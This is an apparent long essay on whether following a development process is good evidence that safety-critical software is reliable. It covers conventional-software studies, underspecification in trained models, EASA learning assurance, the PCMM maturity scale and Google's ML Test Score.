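In 2025 Derek Jones asked on a mailing list for system-safety engineers what evidence there was that following a process leads to reliable code. Ladkin (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, answered with the project histories of Praxis, a British software company. In one public project with the US National Security Agency, Praxis engineers tried to write a fault-free access-control system of about 10,000 lines. Ladkin recalls that two bugs eventually turned up.

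*Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) reports that good practice leaves less than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code. Praxis measured 0.22 per thousand on a helicopter-landing system in 1997 and 0.04 per thousand on a smart-card system in 1999. The company counted its own defects, and could count only those that somebody had found. Still, counting alone is unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference between ordinary good practice and the best result.

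Yet the same article says that no one has shown a reliable correlation between following a process model and the quality of the product. The two claims are consistent because Ladkin credits methods that use mathematics to establish properties of the code itself, such as whether it does what the design requires, and the results of those methods are product evidence. The Praxis record therefore supports particular techniques used by people who were good at them, and is much weaker support for process compliance in general.

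Skill is hard to write into a standard. The book chapter *The Use of Formal Methods* gives a hypothetical example in which an experienced engineer proves that a design meets its requirements, and a summer intern who is learning the tool is then given the same task. Both could tick the same box in the IEC 61508 tables, but an assessor would have far less reason to trust the intern's proof.

Studies of process maturity compare larger numbers of projects. The Capability Maturity Model rates how well an organisation has defined and controlled its software development, with 5 as the highest level. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) examined 30 software products from one large IT firm and found that higher maturity went with higher product quality. Higher maturity also took more development effort, but the firm saved more effort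 than that by having fewer defects to fix. *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan) followed development over time and found effects in the same direction.

This is evidence that process and quality are correlated, though it comes from one research group. With a single firm, it is also hard to separate maturity from other things that improved as the firm matured, such as its tools and its staff's experience. Agrawal and Chari studied 37 level 5 projects from four organisations and found that high maturity reduced the influence of most factors thought to affect effort, quality and development time. The study included no projects at lower levels, however, so it could not compare quality between levels.

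El Emam and Birk (1999), in *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measure of Software Requirements Analysis Process Capability*, tested whether a high score for requirements analysis predicted a better project. Over two years, assessors used ISO/IEC 15504, a standard for scoring software processes, to score 56 projects around the world, and questionnaires recorded outcomes such as productivity and the ability to stay within budget. In organisations with more than 50 IT staff, higher scores were associated with higher productivity but did not predict any other outcome. In smaller organisations, the scores predicted none of the outcomes.

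They also show why a combined score can look more impressive than its parts. Suppose assessors add up *k* standardised scores, each of which has an average correlation *r* with performance, while the scores have an average correlation *c* with one another. The total then correlates with performance at

$$\frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,c}}$$

If each of ten activity scores has a correlation of 0.2 with performance and 0.3 with each of the other scores, their sum has a correlation of about 0.33 with performance. The total predicts performance better, which might help a customer choose a supplier. But this doesn't show that any one of the ten activities does much good, and a standard that prescribes all ten may include several that do nothing.

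Fenton and Neil (1998) report in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards* that they came across more than 250 software engineering standards but found no evidence that any of them was effective, meaning that its proper use improves the resulting software at a reasonable cost. They had looked in the literature and run a few studies of their own on company standards. This doesn't prove that the standards fail. Fenton and Neil were more worried that nobody could ever find out, because the requirements in most standards are too vague to determine which products followed them.

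### Whether stricter levels remove more

McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, asked whether risk varies with integrity level. Habli and colleagues quote his conclusion that the evidence "does not support the assumptions" that processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he adds that his assessment is not conclusive. They also quote Redmill, another safety engineer, who in 2000 described the processes assigned to each level as value judgements about what a reasonable claim would need.

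The most direct comparison comes from German and Mooney, whose 2001 results Thomas summarises. They ran static analysis, which examines code without executing it, on avionics software written to level A or level B of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. They found no significant difference in defects between the two levels, but large differences between programming languages. Code in C had one defect in every 6 to 60 lines, while code in SPARK, a restricted language designed to make such checking easier, had one in every 250. They judged about 1% of the anomalies to have safety implications.

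Levels A and B are the two highest levels, so a study comparing them cannot show whether level A code is better than level D code. The study also counted anomalies, not failures in flight. Even so, the premise depends on this kind of comparison, and the study found no clear difference. Thomas concludes that engineers should abandon integrity levels. He argues that the methods that reduce defects also save money, so there is no reason to reserve them for higher levels.

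Bishop raises program size as another difficulty. The number of faults tends to grow in proportion to the number of lines, so a process that leaves 3 faults in a program of 1,000 lines might leave 3,000 in one of a million lines. Both programs could have the same integrity level and process records.

### From faults to failure rates

Even if stricter levels did remove more mistakes, someone would still have to work out what failure rate the remaining ones produce. Habli and colleagues locate their inductive gap here. An integrity requirement limits the chance that a function fails, but compliance with a process standard only gives people grounds to believe that the reviews took place and that the test results are trustworthy. Developers would have to argue that this degree of confidence is enough for the required failure rate, and those who only demonstrate compliance never make that argument.

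Fenton and Neil point out that process standards work in car manufacturing, where products are standardised and production is repeatable. If a production line has made a million good brake discs, that record is strong evidence that the next disc will be good. A new program is a new design that its developers' process has never produced before, so the record of that process is weaker evidence that the program is correct.

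Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, try to cross the gap with numbers. Their barrier model treats development as a series of stages at which people introduce faults, interspersed with reviews and tests that catch some of them. The number of faults left at release is

$$N = \sum_i R_i \prod_{j \ge i} (1 - D_{ij})$$

Here *R*ᵢ is the number of faults of type *i* that the developers introduce, and *D*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of the type *i* faults reaching barrier *j* that the barrier catches. Suppose the brake code's developers introduce 20 faults in the requirements and 100 in the code. Reviewers catch 60% of the requirements faults and 70% of the coding faults. Testers then catch half of the remaining requirements faults and 80% of the remaining coding faults. That leaves 20 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4 requirements faults and 100 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 coding faults,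 or 10 in all.

Bloomfield and Guerra tried the model on two projects at a company that makes safety-critical systems. The first had about 1,500 lines of code and very full records, from which they reconstructed what the developers had done rather than what the plan described. Its design and code reviews caught at most about 30% of the faults, compared with 40% to 90% in published industry data. Results varied even within this project. The developers went through the same stages twice, and at the requirements stage they found 0.47 faults per 100 lines the first time and 2.00 the second.

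Using rates from the first project, the model gave a 50% chance that the second contained between 2 and 7 residual faults, with a middle estimate of about 4. Users found 5 in the field. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one project at the same company, Bloomfield and Guerra had doubts about its data, and a range with a 50% probability is not a severe test. The model also assumes the company keeps working as it did before, which a takeover or a project under stress could change.

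When they scaled all the detection rates in the model up or down, the total number of faults that developers found hardly changed, but the number left in the product changed a good deal. A long list of corrected faults therefore gives assessors poor evidence that few remain.

A result by Bishop and Bloomfield then converts the remaining faults into a failure rate. Suppose a fault causes failures at a constant rate φ, and developers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it survives *T* hours of operation is *e*^(−φ*T*), so its expected contribution to the failure rate afterwards is φ*e*^(−φ*T*). If φ is large, the fault has probably shown itself already. If φ is small, it does little harm. The worst value is φ = 1/*T*, at which the contribution is 1/(*eT*), and *N* faults together therefore contribute at most

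$$\lambda \le \frac{N}{eT}$$

With 10 faults and 10,000 hours of operation, the bound is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. It holds only if the software meets the same mix of conditions before and after. Bishop used the formula in reverse to calculate how many dangerous faults each level of IEC 61508 allows after 10,000 hours. Values below 1 are expected numbers of faults, so they imply a corresponding probability that the software has no dangerous fault.

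| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour, upper limit | Expected dangerous faults allowed | Required probability of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.27 | 73% |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.027 | 97% |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0027 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 | 99.97% |

Moving from level 1 to level 4 thus means cutting the expected number of dangerous faults by a factor of 1,000. No effect reported in the studies of maturity or integrity levels is close to that size.

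Bishop also had data from a real system of 200,000 lines, whose developers had followed a process that complied with level 1. They found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. From the trend in discoveries, Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained after 1,060 hours of final testing. That gives a worst-case average of 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, while level 1 requires at least 100,000. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the worst case looks pessimistic, but even Bishop's most optimistic estimate, which he calls unjustifiable, is only 14,000 hours. The system was acceptable because other safeguards caught its dangerous failures. He calculates that the same process would have met level 1 for a program of 10,000 lines.

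Software can also contain many faults and rarely fail. Ladkin cites a study of faults that customers reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. A third of the reports concerned faults expected to cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could remove hundreds of such faults without making the software noticeably more reliable.

### The service record

The best evidence for the argument's conclusion comes from software already in use. Habli and colleagues cite Shooman's analysis of US aviation data, which suggests that some software has achieved failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is a thousand times better than testing before release could show, though still short of the 10⁻⁹ rate they associate with level A.

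Short attempted the same for railway signalling at integrity level 4. He estimated how many units of five kinds of equipment were in service and for how long, mostly from manufacturers' publications, and arrived at 710 million equipment hours. He found no reports of accidents due to unsafe failures of such systems. To avoid concluding that accidents are impossible, he assumed one, which gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. (At 95% confidence, the formula for failure-free tests gives about 4 × 10⁻⁹.)

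The target for level 4 applies to unsafe failures, however, and most of these cause no accident. Railways publish little about them, so Short used British cases of trains passing red signals as a guide. About one in 500 of the potentially dangerous cases led to an accident. Assuming 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident, he inferred an unsafe failure rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the range for level 2. When he added a guess at the operating hours of equipment for which he had no data, the rate fell to about 10⁻⁸, at the edge of level 4. His figures are upper limits from incomplete data, so they neither confirm that the equipment meets the target nor show that it misses it. They also can't show whether the level 4 process caused the low failure rate, because he had no figures for signalling at lower levels.

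Graydon and Holloway develop this last point, arguing that conformance to a standard and safe operation may occur together because careful developers produce both. Several participants in their 2014 workshop thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared. Assessors also differ in strictness, so two products that conform to the same standard may have been held to quite different levels of rigor.

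To find out whether a standard works, researchers would first have to define "works", and the workshop produced four candidate definitions. A standard might limit the uncertainty in a claim about the software, stop developers from making particular mistakes, raise developers' competence or keep out incompetent ones, or give certifiers the leverage to demand a safer design. Each definition calls for a different study. For example, researchers could test the second by counting mistakes of known types, but a standard that prevents those could still fail to prevent a new type. Researchers would also need to separate the standard as written from the standard as assessors apply it, and companies keep much of the necessary data confidential. Graydon and Holloway call the present reliance on standards an unplanned experiment, in which developers build the software and learn afterwards whether it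 was safe.

For conventional software, it is well established that testing has limits and that faults come from human mistakes, although many of these faults enter with the requirements. There is moderate evidence that development activities remove mistakes, and it is strongest for methods that check the code itself. There is almost no direct evidence that each stricter level of rigor removes more mistakes, and none that justifies inferring the failure rates in IEC 61508 from the level used to develop the software.

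The remaining ground for trust is the history of particular industries, in which experienced organisations have built similar systems for decades, changed them gradually, and surrounded them with other safeguards and watchful regulators. A supplier that has made brake controllers for twenty years can cite that history when it follows the same process for the next one. A newcomer has much less history to cite, even if it follows the same standard exactly and holds an identical certificate.

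## Why a good process says less about a trained model

Suppose the brake supplier with twenty years of experience also wins the contract for the stop-sign detector, and its engineers work as carefully and keep records as complete as before. The argument for trusting its brake code was that testing is limited, that certain activities remove human mistakes, and that stricter processes lead to lower failure rates. Some of these steps are much weaker than others when the engineers train a model instead of writing a program.

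### Which premises survive training

Testing has the same limits for conventional software and trained models, because the number of tests needed doesn't depend on how the component was built.

The premise that software fails because people make mistakes is weaker for a trained model. A detector can miss a sign even though every label was right, the training code worked as intended, and nobody broke a rule. Parameters that fit the training photographs can still give a wrong answer on a photograph unlike any of them. Collecting too few photographs might count as a mistake, but if the only evidence of it is the detector's later failure, a reviewer could not have found it beforehand.

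Reviews also become less useful. In the brake code, a reviewer can find the line that starts braking at a certain distance and compare it with the requirement. The detector's behaviour comes from millions of parameters, none of which stands for "octagon" or "50 metres". Structural coverage also means little, because a network does almost the same arithmetic on every image and a single photograph exercises nearly all of its code. Engineers can still review the data and the training code, and stricter reviews may well find more mistakes there. But these mistakes account for only some of the ways the detector can fail.

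The argument for conventional software also rests on an obvious, rarely stated premise: the text that reviewers read determines what the program does. Engineers who compile the same brake code twice with the same tools get the same program, but if they run the training pipeline twice, they may get two different detectors. They can make training repeatable by tightly controlling the hardware and software and recording the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. The records then determine the detector, but knowing the seed doesn't help a reviewer judge whether the detector finds signs.

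### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied what this freedom does in practice in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Developers who judge models by held-out scores cannot choose between them, so the model they get depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed. This is harmless if the models also behave alike on other data.

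Their simplest example needs no neural network. A standard model of an epidemic has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and *D*, the number of days for which a person stays infectious. At the start, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early case counts therefore fix that difference and nothing else. If the rate is 0.2 per day, then β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 fits the counts, and so does β = 0.7 with *D* = 2. In this model, the largest share of the population infected at one time is

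$$1-\frac{1+\ln R}{R}, \qquad R=\beta D$$

The first pair gives an *R* of 3 and an epidemic that peaks with 30% of people infected. The second gives an *R* of 1.4 and a peak of 4.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues simulated such forecasts, the result depended on the starting value of *D* in the fitting procedure. Two forecasts that fitted the early data identically had peaks orders of magnitude apart.

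Some failures outside the test set have a different cause. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around the spots they judged cancerous. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so any model that did as well as possible on those data would use them. A careful data audit could find the ink, and the finding would apply to every model from the pipeline. With underspecification, the same data can produce either a good model or a bad one, so a data audit gives the same result for both.

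### What changes when only the seed changes

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in larger systems by retraining models many times on the same data with the same method, changing the seed or a similarly minor choice. After confirming that the models had similar held-out scores, they ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a behaviour that the ordinary test does not.

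| Models | What varied | Held-out test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers (ResNet-50) | Seed | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 30 larger image classifiers (BiT) | Seed and type of random starting values in the final training stage | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Images with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
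| 100 language models (BERT) that work out whom a pronoun refers to | Seeds in both training stages | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with the share of women in each occupation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The 50 classifiers in the first row scored almost the same on ordinary photographs. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, the spread in their scores was more than 20 times as wide. A classifier one standard deviation above the average got 22.1% right, and one a standard deviation below got 17.3%. Scores on ordinary photographs did little to predict which classifiers would do better on corrupted images, since the correlations were all too weak to distinguish from zero.

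However, this spread of a few percentage points is small compared with the 56 points of accuracy that the average classifier lost to pixelation. An engineer who stress-tested any one of the 50 classifiers would have found the main weakness of all of them. The seed's effect also depended on the test, and on images with altered brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

Models with equal scores can still give different answers. On average, a pair of the 50 classifiers disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary photographs and about 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

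The language models had to decide, for example, whether "she" referred to a doctor or to somebody else in the sentence. The grammar and meaning of each test sentence settled the question, but a model could also have learned to guess from the sex ratio in each occupation. How much the models did this varied with the seed, almost independently of their accuracy. Earlier researchers had found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type.

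D'Amour and colleagues also retrained a model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients, making 15 versions with different random seeds and network units. All had similar held-out scores. Staff take routine blood samples in the morning, so the time of a test partly reflects the ward's schedule rather than the patient's condition. When the researchers shifted the times in the records and removed blood tests unrelated to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between versions. These changes also altered the decisions of two versions that differed only in their seeds, mostly at different points in the patients' records.

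D'Amour and colleagues' results on medical images are weaker. Ten models for classifying skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could easily explain the variation in three of the four types they analysed, and they call the fourth result exploratory. They think their method underestimates the problem, because most of their experiments changed little besides the random seed, while developers also change learning rates, software and much else between versions.

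They conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, not to the learning algorithm that produced it. The swap test is based on this reasoning.

In a later medical study, *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) examined whether more data or an added requirement can help. They used the records of 85,432 men with prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years after treatment. After surveying five clinicians, they chose nine features, including age and tumour stage, for which an increase should only lower the predicted chance of survival. A model trained in the usual way on about 68,000 patients broke this rule, and its predictions went up and down as the stage increased. A second model, with the rule built into the training algorithm, obeyed it. Both scored 0.77 on a measure of how often a model ranks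 a patient who survived above one who died.

They repeated the comparison with training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random sets of each size. The scores overlapped at every size above 200. The difference between the two models' predictions shrank as the data grew, then levelled off above zero.

Adding the rule changes the pipeline, so these experiments don't measure the effect of changing only the seed. They show that models with equal test scores can differ in ways that matter to doctors, even with a lot of data. They also support a prediction by D'Amour and colleagues that adding a requirement to an underspecified pipeline doesn't necessarily reduce its score. That holds only for sound requirements, since rules that contradicted the clinicians' knowledge made the model worse. The evidence comes from one case study, whose patients were somewhat healthier than those in the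 full database.

### Two detectors with the same records

The brake supplier runs its training pipeline twice, with seeds 17 and 18, and gets detectors A and B. All of its photographs come from drives between April and November. The operating domain excludes driving in snow, so the team saw no need for winter pictures. But snow can stick to a sign for days after it falls, and approaching that sign on a clear road under a blue sky is inside the domain.

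Every stop sign in the training photographs has both an octagonal outline and white lettering, so a detector can find the signs by responding to either. Suppose that, because of their random starting values, detector A came to depend on the outline and detector B on the lettering. On a held-out test set, a random share of the same drives, each detector misses 4 of 10,000 approaches, which is just few enough to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

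Now suppose that snow covers the lettering on 1 in 500 of a year's approaches, and that A misses 5% of those signs while B misses 60%. If both miss 0.4 signs per 1,000 on all other approaches, as they did in the test, their overall misses per 1,000 approaches are

$$\text{A: } 0.998\times 0.4+0.002\times 50 = 0.5 \qquad \text{B: } 0.998\times 0.4+0.002\times 600 = 1.6$$

Detector A meets the requirement and detector B does not, although both had the same data audit, code review, settings and staff. Their training-loss curves differ slightly, but nobody could tell from the curves which feature of the sign each detector uses. Anyone who accepts A because of its records has to accept B as well. At most, the records support a claim about the pipeline, for example that a certain share of its detectors meet the requirement. Estimating that share would still require testing several detectors on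 snow-covered signs.

A truly random sample of the year's driving would have shown the difference between them. Among 10,000 approaches, about 20 would have had snow on the lettering, and B would have missed about 12 of those. The actual test did not show the difference because the team split one collection of photographs into training and test sets, so neither had any from winter. Such splits are standard practice, and D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification in terms of this kind of held-out test.

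### Building better checks into the pipeline

A defender of process evidence can fairly object that this team had a bad process. A good data audit would have compared the photographs with the operating domain and shown that none were taken between December and March. The team could then have added winter pictures, which would probably have improved both detectors. Audits are also good at finding bad labels. If the labellers had skipped every half-hidden sign, any detector from the pipeline would have learned to ignore such signs, and more testing against the same labels would not have revealed the problem.

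But auditors look for gaps only among the conditions that somebody thought to list. Adding five surface conditions (clean, snow-covered, muddy, stickered or behind a branch) would increase the earlier 36 combinations of weather, light and sign size to 180, and the list would still omit bent signs. If a condition is missing from the photographs, the pipeline may or may not produce a detector that can handle it.

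The supplier could instead make a stress test part of the pipeline, so that every new detector has to find at least 900 of 1,000 snow-covered signs before release. The written procedure is process evidence, since it is the same for A and B. The result for the detector in the car, such as B finding only about 400, is product evidence. Developers lose that evidence if they run the stress test on one detector and install a later one. They weaken it if they train 20 detectors and report the best snow result, unless they test that detector again on fresh pictures of snow-covered signs. When D'Amour and colleagues compared language models on several stress tests, the results on different tests mostly correlated weakly, so a detector's result on snow may be a poor guide to how it handles mud.

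Averaging several models makes a pipeline's output more consistent, but not necessarily better. Suppose 70% of training runs produce a detector that depends on the lettering, and the supplier installs nine detectors that vote. If the runs are independent, such detectors will form a majority in 90% of groups, and those groups will tend to miss snow-covered signs. If only 30% of runs produced such detectors, they would form a majority in only 10% of groups. In both cases, testing one group of nine is a better guide to the next group than testing one detector is to the next detector. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging may do no better on stress tests than carefully choosing one model.

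A rule like the one in the prostate-cancer study works differently. If engineers implement it correctly, the training algorithm can only return models that obey it, so evidence about the process is enough for that one behaviour. Such rules are hard to write, though. An algorithm can enforce "predicted survival must not rise with tumour stage" because the rule relates two numbers, but nobody knows how to write "find the sign under the snow" as a rule about pixels.

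### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators have had to adapt a process-based system to these problems. The second version of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024, proposes "learning assurance" as an extension of the methods for conventional software. Learning assurance consists of planned, systematic actions to establish, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. It also aims to ensure that the component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance and works well enough on new and difficult inputs. The definition therefore includes claims about both the learning process and the trained model.

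Conventional aircraft development follows a V-shaped process, down from the requirements to the code and back up through tests at each level. Learning assurance uses a W-shaped one. Developers go down from the requirements to the data and the training plan, and up through training to tests of the trained model. They then go down again to convert the model for the aircraft's hardware, and up through tests of the converted version. EASA warns that developers may need a new test set if they change the data or settings after a bad result.

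The objectives are a mixture of process and product evidence:

| Objective | Could a swap change the evidence? | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the data cover the operating domain in realistic proportions | No | Process |
| Keep the test data independent of the training data | No | Process, as backing for test results |
| Analyse how random starting values and changes to the training data affect the result | No | Process |
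| Put a bound on the difference between performance in development and in service | Depends on the method | Process or product |
| Measure the trained model on the test set | Yes | Product, if the measure reflects the requirement |
| Test the trained model in difficult conditions, such as snow and fog | Yes | Product, if the requirement covers them |

The third objective resembles the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues. If the supplier trained 50 detectors and all of them found snow-covered signs, it would have good reason to expect that the fifty-first would too. This result would still be evidence about the pipeline, but it would make tests of one detector more informative about the others, at least for snow.

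The objective on performance bounds shows how expensive it can be to cover a whole pipeline at once. One formula in the *Concept Paper* uses the VC dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of examples that a family of models could label in every possible way. With *n* training examples, the difference between the error rate in training and the error rate in service is, with probability at least 1 − δ, less than

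$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

To bring this below 1 in 1,000 for a family with a VC dimension of one million, the supplier would need about 17 trillion labelled examples. Even with a VC dimension of 100, it would need about 1.7 billion. Testing one finished detector takes 2,995 approaches without a miss. The formula requires so many examples because it covers every model in the family, whichever one training selects. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests instead calculating bounds from a large test set, which would be product evidence.

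EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find workable methods for the hardest of these objectives. In *MLEAP*, the executive summary of the project's 2024 final report, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues describe trials on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. They found that performance bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. They also warn that some measures used for this purpose correlate negatively with performance on new data.

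Data audits turned out to be harder than the objective suggests. Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether data are complete and representative, and no method they tried could isolate even some of them. They call the information from all the methods "fuzzy" and say experts have to interpret it. Audits are hard partly because measuring how well data represent the world requires knowing the true range and frequency of what happens there, and partly because models need extra examples of rare cases to learn them. If 1 real approach in 500 has snow on the lettering, the supplier might put such signs in 1 training photograph in 20, which improves coverage but makes the proportions less realistic.

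The project did better on the robustness of trained models. The consortium judged statistical tests and formal proofs suitable for several properties, though most of the proofs cover only small regions around particular inputs. It had some commercial interest in this conclusion, since one of its three members, Numalis, sells a tool for such proofs. The target for the damage-spotting task was 95% accuracy. Galibert and colleagues point out that developers also need to know how the errors in the remaining 5% of cases are distributed, which an audit of the pipeline could not show.

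The *Concept Paper* is preparatory guidance and is not binding. It leaves many of the methods to an industry standard (ED-324/ARP6983) that a joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE was then drafting. At first, EASA will not accept components trained on labelled data, like the detector, if they include items at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, because operating experience is limited and accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives do not yet exist. Components trained on unlabelled data are restricted to level D. Regulators of conventional software depend most on process at level A.

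## Maturity scores and management certificates

Few people who depend on a learned component will read its data audit or code reviews. They are more likely to see a summary, such as a maturity score, which grades how thoroughly a team carried out a set of activities, or a certificate that an organisation manages its work properly. Someone who sees only the summary may conclude that the component works.

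### A maturity scale for simulations

Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), of Sandia National Laboratories, wanted to grade computer simulations of systems that nobody can fully test, such as nuclear weapons and underground stores of nuclear waste. In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, they report trying several existing scales and finding it unclear whether those scales measured the work behind a simulation or the quality of its results. One scale ran from "It runs first time step", through "There is blind trust in the result", to a model whose uncertainty is negligible. A simulation's score could rise because its developers checked it more carefully or because it became more accurate, and nobody could tell which from the score.

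The Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) has six elements. Assessors give each element a level from 0 to 3, or a fraction such as 1.5 when the work meets only part of a level.

| Element | Level 0 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Little or no detail of the real system | Every component modelled as built |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Unknown or purely empirical model | Physics-based throughout, with minimal calibration |
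| Code verification | Hardly any software tests | Rigorous benchmark tests of all important algorithms |
| Solution verification | Unknown or large numerical errors | Small numerical errors in all important outputs |
| Model validation | Few comparisons with measurements, if any | Accuracy measured for all important outputs, in directly relevant conditions |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | No treatment of uncertainty | Comprehensive treatment of uncertainty |

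At level 0, developers rely on their own judgement. Level 1 requires some informal assessment, level 2 requires some formal assessment and peer review, and level 3 requires formal assessment, essentially all of it done by independent reviewers. The report's summary specifies external reviewers at level 2, but a later section specifies internal ones, so two careful assessors could score the same work differently.

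A level therefore measures how much evidence there is about a simulation, how good that evidence is and who has checked it. Oberkampf and colleagues state in their abstract that the PCMM "does not assess whether" the simulation effort, "the accuracy of the predictions" or the engineered system's performance satisfies its requirements. They left requirements out on purpose because the error a project can accept depends on its budget, on what happens if a part fails and on the decision maker's attitude to risk, and because they had found that such requirements keep changing.

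Their example is a team that has never studied the uncertainty in its simulation and so scores 0 on the last element. The team then runs the simulation many times and finds that variation in weld strength has a large effect on the result, which raises its score to 1. The simulation is as accurate as before, but the decision maker now knows one reason it might be wrong.

Solution verification works differently from the other elements. A simulation solves its equations approximately, usually on a grid, and a coarse grid adds errors. Its levels 2 and 3 require evidence that these numerical errors are small. Otherwise, engineers comparing the simulation with an experiment would be testing the physics model and the numerical errors together. Model validation has no equivalent condition, and Oberkampf and colleagues say explicitly that a higher validation level does not require closer agreement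 with experiment. However, the validation score can be at most two levels above the lower of the two verification scores, so a validation score of 3 requires a score of at least 1 on both verification elements.

### Two learned simulators

The PCMM was designed for simulations that solve physical equations, but applying it to learned ones makes the difference between maturity and accuracy easy to see. Suppose the brake supplier has two neural networks, C and D, that predict a loaded van's stopping distance on a wet road. The supplier wants to know whether the van has enough room to stop if a stop sign is reported 50 metres away. Both networks learned entirely from measurements, so they score 0 for physics fidelity, however accurate they are. Both score at least 1 for each kind of verification.

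Outside experts tested C in braking trials with the right loads and road surfaces. They worked out the uncertainty of their own instruments and obtained C's predictions before revealing the results. C was wrong by up to 30%. The experts documented this error thoroughly, and C scores 3 for validation. D's developers compared it with a few old trials of a lighter van, whose measurement errors nobody recorded. D therefore scores 1, although it is in fact never wrong by more than 5%.

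If the van actually needs 40 metres, C may predict between 28 and 52 metres, while D will predict between 38 and 42. A project that tolerates errors of up to 10% should use D. But the PCMM also lets a project set a required level for each element, and it colours each score by how it compares with that level. If the supplier requires level 2 for validation, C's box is green, meaning that it meets or exceeds the requirement, and D's is yellow.

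C's high score is still useful because it is evidence for the 30% figure. Engineers who trust that figure can allow for it. C may predict as little as 70% of the true distance, so if it predicts 28 metres, they should plan for up to 28 / 0.7 = 40 metres. We know D's error is 5% only because that is part of the example's setup, so an engineer who has only D's records would be right not to rely on D yet. If experts then tested D as thoroughly as they tested C, its score would rise to 3 without any change to D.

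The swap test also shows that the score is process evidence and the measured error is product evidence. If the supplier replaced C with another network from the same pipeline and the experts repeated their trials, the new network would also score 3, but its error might be 3% or 60%.

Combining scores loses more information. Oberkampf and colleagues advise against it and say that averaging the six elements is like calculating a chain's strength by averaging the strength of its links. Because they expect managers to demand a single figure anyway, they suggest always giving the minimum, average and maximum together. In their example, four subsystems with six scores each reduce to 0.0, 1.1 and 2.0, so a manager can at least start by asking about the zero.

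### Google's ML Test Score

In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google proposed a score specifically for machine learning. It is based on 28 tests, seven each on data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for having a system that runs it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four category totals, so it can't exceed 7.

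Applying the swap test to the result of each test sorts them as follows:

| What the result is evidence about | Tests | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline and the team (process) | All seven data tests; code review; tuned settings; known effect of an ageing model; reproducible training; unit tests of the model specification; integration test of the pipeline; debugging tools; ability to return to an earlier model; notice of changes in other systems; checks on input data; computing speed and memory | 18 |
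| Whether measurements can be believed (process, as backing) | Test metrics agree with results in service; inputs are the same in training and in service | 2 |
| The particular model, but not its required behaviour | Age; numerical stability | 2 |
| The particular model's behaviour, depending on the requirement | Better than a simpler model; performance across groups of users; trial on a small share of live traffic | 3 |
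| The particular model's behaviour (product) | Quality on important subsets of the data; quality before release; quality on live data | 3 |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, computing speed would move down the table if retraining changed it and the stop-sign detector had to respond within a fixed time. The most valuable test for the detector is probably the one on important subsets, because a team could use it to measure the miss rate on rainy nights separately.

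All the points are process evidence, including those for the last three tests, because a team earns them for running a test, whatever the result. If an automatic check finds every night that the detector misses 5 signs in 1,000, the team still gets its point. Breck and colleagues do tell teams to fix the system when a test fails, and a team that does so will probably end up with a better detector. One test, the check before release, must either approve a model or block it, so if the check works and its threshold matches the requirement, any model in service has passed. A reviewer would need to see the threshold as well as the point.

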